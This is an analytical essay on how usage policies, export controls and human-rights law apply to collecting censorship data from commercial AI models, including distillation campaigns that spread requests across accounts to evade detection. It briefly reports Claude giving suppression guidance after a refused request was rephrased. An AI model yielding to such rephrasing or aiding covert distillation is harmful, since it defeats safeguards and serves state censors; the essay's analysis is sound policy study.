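Three kinds of company rule could apply to someone collecting censorship data from a commercial model: bans on training other models on the outputs, on censoring or spying for governments, and on using the service in certain countries or on behalf of owners there. The usage policies of the main American companies differ a good deal on all three. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Google last changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on 17 December 2024.

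| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outputs | Bans training any AI model without permission | Bans helping to train models meant to replace OpenAI's | Nothing in this policy |
| Censorship by name | Yes, for governments | No | No |
| Nearest other rule | Bans surveillance and misleading information | Bans interfering with human rights; police and intelligence uses need approval | Bans monitoring people without consent |
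| Location and ownership | Bans use from unsupported regions such as China, and by companies mostly owned there | Service unavailable in China | Nothing in this policy |

### Training other models

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the broadest training ban because it covers every kind of model. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for individual subscribers, forbid using Claude to develop competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for businesses, forbid training "competing AI models". A small filter that labels social media posts barely competes with Claude, so the Commercial Terms alone might allow a business to train one on Claude's labels. But they also require customers to follow the Usage Policy, which forbids it.

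OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January, forbid individuals to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Its much more detailed November usage policies now forbid customers to supply labels, scores, rankings, corrections or filtered data for training, which covers nearly every form of censorship data. However, the ban applies only to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". That clearly includes a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT, but probably not a ministry's filter for deleting posts, unless OpenAI argues that the filter replaces the moderation tools it offers developers.

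In March 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* banned using the services "to develop machine learning models or related technology". Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, from the same year, banned only models that compete with Google Cloud's own services or software. Both texts are over three years old, and Google may have replaced them.

### Censoring for a government

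Anthropic prohibits using its models to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". This clause covers labelling posts for a state censor, but it less clearly covers what Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing. Producing censorship-safe rewrites is not the same as analysing or identifying content. And a company that prepares its own chatbot for a regulator's test is obeying a government, which may not count as acting on its behalf.

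Anthropic could reply that the clause is only one example in a list under a heading that forbids using Claude for censorship, and that under its Commercial Terms the word "including" does not limit a list. But the same terms provide that section titles are only for convenience, so a customer could argue that the heading itself does not prohibit anything. Anthropic didn't need to settle the point in February, when it described the three Chinese campaigns as violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions without mentioning a censorship rule.

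The rules that cover propaganda are easier to identify. Anthropic found state media outlets and government propaganda offices using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that this was already prohibited, but by rules scattered across several sections, which Anthropic has now merged into one on deceptive campaigns. The new section also covers building tools for such campaigns. A state newspaper that publishes propaganda under its own name doesn't deceive anyone about the source, so only the separate ban on misleading information would apply to it.

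OpenAI forbids using its services to interfere with people's "exercise of human rights" but does not mention censorship. The Oversight Board points out that international human rights law protects political criticism, so OpenAI could treat work for a state censor as a violation, but customers have to guess whether it would. The approval rule for national security, law enforcement and intelligence would apply to a police unit that monitors opinion, but it is less clear whether an internet regulator counts as law enforcement.

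No rule in Google's policy covers a censor's filter. The policy bans tracking people without their consent and making misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes with intent to deceive, but a filter that silently deletes posts about a protest neither tracks people nor makes misleading claims.

All three companies can make exceptions. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate, OpenAI may exempt approved partners, and Google may allow a use whose public benefits substantially outweigh the harm.

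The companies also all require users to obey the law, and some laws require censorship. Taken literally, these rules forbid a user in Thailand from using any of the companies' models to write a poem insulting the king.

### Countries and owners

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its regional restrictions to companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places such as China. Anthropic said one reason was that such companies could use Claude for distillation. A commentator quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major American AI company. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars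 Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Since November, OpenAI has also required services to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models.

Rules that bar users by country are the easiest to apply, because nobody has to decide what counts as censorship. A Chinese laboratory breaks such a rule by using Claude for any purpose. But the rule also shuts out novelists and historians in China, and it doesn't restrict censors in countries that Anthropic serves.

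### Five hard cases

Suppose a British publisher wants to sell a history of modern China on the mainland and asks Claude to find and soften the passages a Chinese censor would object to. No rule forbids this. Although Claude would be identifying content that a censor would remove, it would be doing so for the publisher, which trains no model and is based in a country Anthropic serves. If a Chinese company owned the publisher, the ownership rule would apply. If the publisher asked Claude to replace the awkward facts with invented ones, the request would break Anthropic's ban on misleading information about events.

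The rules also allow a scholar to have a model write sensitive questions and harmless versions of them to test chatbots for censorship. OpenAI expressly permits research and "model evaluation and benchmarking". However, fine-tuning a small model on Claude's answers to study how censorship is learned requires Anthropic's permission, even if the model never leaves the university. Doing the same with ChatGPT's answers is probably allowed, because the small model isn't meant to replace anything.

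The scholar could also break rules on automated use, which are unrelated to politics. Anthropic bars individual subscribers from using Claude through a script unless they have an API key (a credential for programs) or other explicit permission, and OpenAI bars individuals from extracting output automatically. Anyone who wants to collect 10,000 answers with a script therefore needs a developer account.

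Anthropic exempts content moderation, provided that it does not serve a prohibited purpose such as censoring for a government. The exemption should cover a platform that uses Claude to find posts breaking Germany's ban on Nazi symbols, because the platform is moderating its own service to comply with a law. But a Chinese platform that deletes posts about Tiananmen is doing the same. One could argue that the laws differ because Germany bans a narrow class of symbols, in a country where people can freely attack the ban and vote for parties that would repeal it, while China protects its ruling party from criticism. Anthropic's censorship clause does not make this distinction, so only the regional and ownership rules separate the two platforms.

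The German platform would need permission under the training ban to save money by training a small filter on Claude's labels. OpenAI recommended this method to its customers in 2023, and its new rules still seem to allow it if the filter doesn't replace an OpenAI product.

The rules are weakest against a developer who buys old transcripts from a reseller. Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to "anyone who submits inputs", and the buyer may never have submitted any. The rules apply more clearly to the seller. Anthropic forbids commercial customers to resell access without approval or to help anyone else train a competing model, and OpenAI forbids supplying outputs for training a substitute "even if you do not train the resulting model". A buyer without an account has not agreed to any of these terms. If the buyer has an account for other work, the company can at least close it.

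Claiming ownership of the transcripts would not help the companies much either. Anthropic and OpenAI both assign their rights in the outputs, "if any", to the customer. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, so it could argue that a reseller never acquired the rights, but "if any" means there may be no rights to acquire. Changes to the Commercial Terms do not apply retroactively, so which version applies depends on the age of the transcripts.

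A laboratory that sends 5,000 requests for political rewrites and trains its chatbot on the results breaks Anthropic's training ban, whether it is in Hangzhou or Texas. It also breaks OpenAI's ban if the chatbot is meant as an alternative to OpenAI's models. A laboratory in Hangzhou breaks the regional rule too. Spreading the requests over many accounts to avoid detection breaks another of Anthropic's rules. None of these rules depends on whether the requests are political.

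The result is less certain if the laboratory uses the rewrites only as test questions. OpenAI allows evaluation, and Anthropic's training ban doesn't apply, but Anthropic also forbids commercial customers to use Claude "to build a competing product", which might include testing one. If an American company had Anthropic's permission to train on Claude's outputs and was building a chatbot for a censoring government, the only specific obstacle would be the censorship clause, and it is doubtful whether that clause covers rewrites.

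### How a model should answer

Usage policies set out what customers may do, but not how a model should respond when someone asks it to soften a text to satisfy a censor. The model usually receives a single request and can't check who sent it. OpenAI wants people to have "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create with AI", and Anthropic describes its policy as a balance between beneficial uses and potential harms. Neither policy has a rule for such rewrites, but both aims favour helping an author who asks for one.

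Refusing to help people phrase things cautiously would do the most harm to those who have to write under censorship. A reporter at a controlled newspaper may be able to report a mine collapse only by leaving out who owned the mine. Without help, the reporter may misjudge the wording, and the story is blocked or someone gets into trouble. The Oversight Board warns that when an underlying model refuses to engage in political criticism, it may suppress expression in every product built on it, without users knowing. The Board was concerned with criticism, but a refusal to help with cautious wording would affect those products in the same way.

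The case for refusing is that a rewrite removes true information and any reply may become a training example. A model that softens accounts of arrests for everybody will also soften them for censors. But one refusal deprives a censor of one example out of perhaps 1,500, and a developer can easily get the rest from another model. The reporter could also switch models but is less likely than an AI laboratory to have one running on a private machine.

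A sensible default would be for the model to help people rewrite their own text, decline to add anything false, and tell them what it left out so they know what they are giving up. A censor could use that list of omissions as labels for a filter, so the honest reply is slightly more useful to a censor than a silent rewrite. That risk seems acceptable, since a censor with a written rulebook can get labels in other ways.

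The model should refuse when the request itself reveals a censorship system, for example by naming a government client or asking for hundreds of answers that follow an approved line. Models can already make such distinctions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But a careful censor will leave the client out of the prompt, and Claude gave one security user guidance on suppression after the user rephrased a refused request. Such refusals will therefore mostly stop careless users, and some innocent ones. Anthropic acknowledges that a block by its automatic safeguards does not in itself mean the user has violated the policy, and a model that refuses could tell the user the same.

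### Models that need no permission

These rules are hard to enforce against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. The licence may set conditions, but the developer never sees the prompts and has no account to close. For example, a censor could use OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard to label text under its own policy without OpenAI knowing.

Distillation can also copy a restricted model's abilities into a model without those restrictions. Anthropic warned in February that the risk multiplies if developers release distilled models openly, because the abilities then spread beyond any single government's control. If a developer trained an open-weight model on Claude's political rewrites, other censors could use it to produce more rewrites without going through Anthropic.

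The rules can leave evidence of how people got access to the best hosted models and make that access more expensive, since a banned developer has to go through resellers. A written ban also makes it easier for the company to justify closing accounts and naming the developer in public.

The threat of damages probably adds little deterrence. The Anthropic Commercial Terms exclude lost profits and, apart from claims by third parties, limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which would be trivial for a project of 1,500 short rewrites. The Anthropic Consumer Terms limit only Anthropic's liability, so in theory an employee using a personal subscription could owe more in damages than a company with a commercial account. A court might refuse to apply the commercial limit to somebody who opened accounts fraudulently, and Anthropic could seek an order to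 stop the conduct. In either case, Anthropic would have to identify the customer and then enforce the decision, probably in China.

A censor will accept the cost and risk of covert access to Claude only if Claude's rewrites are noticeably better than those of a model it can run freely. That is doubtful when the rewrites are short deflections in Chinese.

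## Whether export controls apply

An AI company can close accounts and sue, but a government can forbid sales and punish foreign buyers. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Anthropic used its February accusations to argue for those restrictions. The argument has some force for frontier models, which take enormous amounts of computing to train, but very little for censorship systems, which take much less.

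### Anthropic's argument and its critics

Anthropic makes three claims:

1. Export controls protect an American lead in AI, and distillation lets foreign laboratories close the gap by other means.
2. Recent Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, so it does not show that the controls have failed.
3. Distilling at scale requires advanced chips.

Anthropic concludes that distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because a shortage of chips limits both ordinary training and distillation.

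There is good evidence that Chinese developers are trying to close the gap this way, and some of it comes from outside the American companies. In *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

It is far less certain how much of China's progress this explains. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' development work. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, doubts that it is crucial. He says distillation can bring large gains in a skill that a laboratory has no process of its own to train, but researchers have also seen a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make a student model worse.

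Benchmark scores can't settle the matter. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, reproduces an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On this index, the American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that such figures cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of genuine Chinese engineering. The lead grew during 2025 even though, according to the US agencies, distillation was already happening at industrial scale, but it might have grown more without distillation.

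Better evidence would come from developers who lose access to American models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI (Zhipu) missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. That supports Anthropic's first two claims, but the only source is anonymous. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

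The claim that distillation at scale requires advanced chips is the weakest of the three. Anthropic's suppliers, not the laboratories distilling Claude's answers, run the chips that produce them. Lambert argues that Chinese laboratories use American models because they are short of chips, since accessing a "banned" service is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. If so, chip controls also give those laboratories a stronger motive to distil.

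The student's developer does need chips to train on the answers, but not many. The usual estimate of the computing needed for training is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter used, two to process the text and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Lambert's highest estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax together took from Claude was 400 billion tokens. Training a student model on all of them would take about 7.7 × 10^22 operations if it used 32 billion parameters for each token, as Moonshot's Kimi K2 does. An accelerator, a chip specialised for AI, that sustained 3 × 10^14 operations a second would take eight years, but a thousand of them would take three days.

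The next stage, large-scale reinforcement learning, takes far more computing because the student model has to generate its own attempts, and Lambert points out that another model's text cannot replace them. A developer who wants to compete at the frontier therefore still needs many chips. Lambert considers it almost impossible to stop distillation completely and thinks that restricting chip sales would have much more effect. He rejects much of Anthropic's reasoning but gives a better reason for the same policy.

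Even if all three claims were true, the conclusion would not necessarily follow. A chip control that laboratories can get around by collecting answers achieves less than its supporters hoped, and someone might conclude that its benefits don't justify its drawbacks. Anthropic's argument also depends on chips remaining scarce after laboratories have gained what they can from distillation. There is some evidence that they do. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the interval between major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

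The case for controls could also become impossible to test. If slow Chinese progress is evidence that the controls work, and fast progress is evidence only that somebody stole the results, no outcome could count against the controls. Anthropic would need to say how much progress without distillation would change its mind.

Some critics see the accusations as a political campaign. A Chinese official rejected the White House's accusations in April and urged the United States to "stop suppressing China's technological development", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*. Lambert thinks Anthropic put DeepSeek first in its post because Americans know the name, even though DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but he doesn't accuse Anthropic of lobbying.

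The February post is partly lobbying for export controls, which Anthropic says it has "consistently supported". The detail about dissidents helps persuade policymakers in Washington, no matter how few requests it is based on. But Anthropic could still be right about chips, so objections to its three claims can't rely on its motives.

### How much computing a censor needs

Suppose a developer trains a filter model with 1 billion parameters on 150,000 labelled examples of 500 tokens each. DeepSeek's whole campaign had the same number of exchanges, including those that weren't political. The examples contain 75 million tokens, so training takes 6 × 10^9 × 7.5 × 10^7 = 4.5 × 10^17 operations. One accelerator at the speed assumed above would finish in 25 minutes.

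The table compares this filter with a small chatbot and a hypothetical frontier model. The last column uses 760 accelerators because that is roughly how many Nvidia H100 chips a data centre can devote to Chinese companies before a new American rule, described below, requires a licence. The column ignores the time chips spend exchanging data.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | One accelerator | 760 accelerators |
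|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 billion | 75 million | 4.5 × 10^17 | 25 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Small chatbot | 7 billion | 75 million | 3.2 × 10^18 | 3 hours | 14 seconds |
| Frontier model | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1,270 years | 20 months |

The estimate for the filter could be wrong by a large factor without changing the conclusion. Going through the examples three times would take 75 minutes, and a chip a tenth as fast would take about four hours for one pass. Renting even a much faster chip, Nvidia's B300, for 25 minutes would cost about $3. An index quoted by The Business Times put its rental price at $7.19 an hour in late November.

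Writing the examples takes more computing than training on them, and a developer who uses Claude leaves that computing to Anthropic. But writing them with a domestic model doesn't take much computing either. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so it would need about 5.6 × 10^18 operations for all 150,000 examples. One accelerator would take five hours to do this at the same speed, or perhaps fifty in practice, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. V3 is too large for a single chip, but DeepSeek already runs it for the public.

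A large platform has to check every post, but it can find enough chips to run the filter despite chip limits. Checking a billion posts a day at 500 tokens each would take 10^21 operations a day, enough to keep 39 accelerators busy around the clock, or about 200 if they ran at a fifth of the assumed efficiency. Keyword lists can also deal with most posts first, leaving fewer for the filter to check.

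Chip limits can therefore slow the training of frontier models but have little effect on training censorship systems this way. They might have a small indirect effect if they left Chinese developers with worse teacher models. But by 2025 Alibaba and DeepSeek were already using their own models to label and judge text, and export controls cannot remove models that those companies already have.

### What American export law covers

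The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of these controls. It has tightened the rules on advanced chips since October 2022, though not steadily. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the licensing policy on certain chips for China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

For a long time, renting chips abroad was a way around the controls. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. On 12 January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee. On 30 July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress. The think tank IAPS had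 meanwhile argued in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

BIS then acted under its existing powers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other places under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about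 earlier arrangements contestable. BIS is taking comments until January.

A company that answers a Chinese laboratory's prompts is arguably providing it with computing. This might eventually matter at the scale of frontier distillation, but a few thousand political rewrites would be far below the threshold.

American law briefly had a category for AI models themselves. In January 2025, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control on the weights, or parameters, of certain advanced closed models. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the category. In any case, a distiller never obtains the teacher's weights.

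The regulations control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use particular goods and software. They have no special category for a model's answers, and it makes no obvious difference whether a person or a chatbot wrote the information. A detailed answer about manufacturing a controlled chip might need a licence. A paragraph about China's courts that leaves out an imprisoned lawyer, or a label saying that a post is banned, would not need one because neither is technology in this sense.

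### Proposals and penalties for distillation

Distillation is not itself illegal, according to a caption in the Reuters story. On 15 April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which would give the government new powers against foreign companies that do it covertly. The government would assess attacks on closed American models and publish a list of the attackers. The bill would also authorise financial sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill would close a loophole in the chip controls.

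The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the distillation bill 43 to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In June the bill's text reappeared in an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026), apparently for the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the distillation bill.

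Senators from both parties introduced a similar bill on 5 August. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) lists the bill's main parts as naming the foreign companies responsible, helping industry detect them, and authorising export controls and sanctions. A milder proposal in October would have NIST develop guidance against distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

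The White House has made accusations but imposed few consequences. Michael Kratsios made his accusation of 23 April in a memorandum, NSTM-4, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a senior official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation.

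The US government could probably act against distillation without a new law. An article in Just Security recommends using the Entity List and a sanctions order under the president's emergency economic powers, in stages. But being on the Entity List would not necessarily stop a company from collecting answers. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in October 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, both times for reasons other than distillation, and both were among the seven companies that Anthropic accused in September 2026.

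None of these proposals is about censorship. The amendment describes training that follows the model owner's terms as a legitimate research method, fundamentally different from extraction. A Chinese company could therefore face sanctions for covertly collecting mathematics solutions, but could build a censorship system from a model's outputs if it had permission to use them. The bills might also apply to people who study censorship. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports action against large-scale extraction but wants the House bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. A loose definition of extraction might cover a foreign university that trained a small model on Claude's deflections to see how censorship works.

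### The older human-rights rules

Separately, American law has long restricted exports that help governments repress people. The export regulations require licences for "crime control and detection" equipment, such as fingerprint analysers and police restraints, and for related software and technology. After the Tiananmen Square massacre, Congress suspended licences for sending such equipment to China. In October 2020 BIS began to consider human rights when reviewing licence applications for most other controlled items also.

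In March 2023 BIS stated explicitly that protecting human rights could justify placing an organisation on the Entity List. It had already listed SenseTime and other surveillance companies over the repression of Uyghurs. Also in March 2023, the United States and about two dozen other governments published a code of conduct for the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative. They agreed to consider human rights when reviewing exports of goods, software and technology that buyers could use for serious abuses. The code is voluntary, and each government applies it through its own laws.

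These rules work best for a recognisable product with a recognisable buyer. A fingerprint analyser, for example, has a model number and a customs form, and a police bureau has to identify itself to order one. If BIS added censorship filters to its list, a licensing officer could apply the same rules to a finished filter model that a company designed for a foreign police force. But a subscription to a general-purpose chatbot is not a crime-control product just because one customer uses it for censorship.

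Congress has considered rules on censorship technology before. Representative Chris Smith first introduced the Global Online Freedom Act in 2006, after American internet companies had helped China censor search results and identify dissidents. A 2011 version would have limited exports of censorship and surveillance technology to governments that restrict the internet. Smith reintroduced the bill several times, but it never became law.

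In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sued the American company Cisco over network technology it had sold there. They alleged that Cisco knowingly developed technology that helped the authorities persecute them. Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong* (2026) reports that an appeals court revived the case in 2023. The Supreme Court ended it on 23 June 2026 by six votes to three.

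The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over certain violations of international law. The court held that judges cannot create new kinds of claim under that statute, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains. One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which the court held does not cover aiding and abetting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, which criticises the decision, reports that the majority suggested "the political branches" might provide redress instead.

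A dissident would therefore find it very hard to use either law against an AI company whose model had helped to build a censorship system. Even before the ruling, the claim would have been weaker than the one against Cisco, because the Falun Gong members accused Cisco of knowingly developing technology for their persecutors, whereas Anthropic says that DeepSeek's staff deceived it to use Claude. A company that knowingly supplied rewrites to a state censor would be a closer parallel to Cisco, but the ruling would protect that company too. Congress could pass a law allowing such claims.

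### Treating an answer like censorship equipment

The best reason to control the export of an AI model's answers as if they were filtering equipment is that a few thousand labelled examples can give a censorship filter most of what it needs. A government that would block a shipment of filtering machines has little reason to ignore the data that make a filter work.

The same chatbot answer can serve opposite purposes. A list of phrases that a censor would object to can help the censor block them or help a reporter get a story past the censor. Filtering machines also have some innocent uses, such as blocking malicious software, but their buyers and specifications usually give a licensing officer some evidence of how they will be used. A 200-word rewrite from a chatbot provides no such evidence. Licensing officers also take weeks to decide, while a chatbot answers in seconds, so in practice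 the AI company would have to make every decision itself.

Sanctions law would also be difficult to apply. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, does not allow the president to restrict exports of "information or informational materials". The Treasury has interpreted this exemption as covering existing works but not those made to order. On that reading, a chatbot's new answer might not be exempt, but an old transcript might be. The government might then be able to stop DeepSeek from asking Claude a question but not from buying someone else's copy of the reply, which would be an odd result.

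A control based on use would be more workable than one based on content. It could forbid American companies to provide models, labels or rewrites if they know that the customer will use them to censor political speech for a government. The November chip rule also depends on what the supplier knows. A use-based control would settle the doubts about whether Anthropic's censorship clause covers rewrites, and it would apply to companies that have no such clause. It would do little about covert requests, because the company doesn't know the customer's purpose.

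### What restrictions would cost users in censored countries

A law that made companies liable for individual answers would hurt readers most. If a company could be penalized whenever its model helped a censor, but not when the model refused to answer, it would have good reason to block political questions from China, Iran or Russia, and perhaps from anyone using a VPN. That would serve the censor, because someone in Chengdu who wanted to know what had happened to an arrested relative's lawyer would be left with a Chinese chatbot.

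The loss would also fall more heavily on readers than on laboratories, because a laboratory can collect its rewrites once and use them for years, while a reader needs access for every new question. Readers could switch to open-weight models, but many of the models they could run at home are Chinese and carry the restrictions these readers are trying to avoid.

Similarly, American sanctions on Iran led technology companies to withhold ordinary services from Iranians, including tools for communicating and getting around censorship. The Treasury has had to issue exemptions for such services, and widened them in September 2022, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini. Any control on AI answers would need such an exemption from the start, and companies would have to trust it enough to keep serving people whose identity they could not check.

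People in China have less to lose from new American rules than people elsewhere, because Anthropic and OpenAI already exclude the country and anyone who uses their models there has found a way around the ban. The rules would do more harm in countries that censor heavily but where American chatbots are still available. In Thailand, for example, a rule against helping censors could easily lead companies to refuse to help satirists as well.
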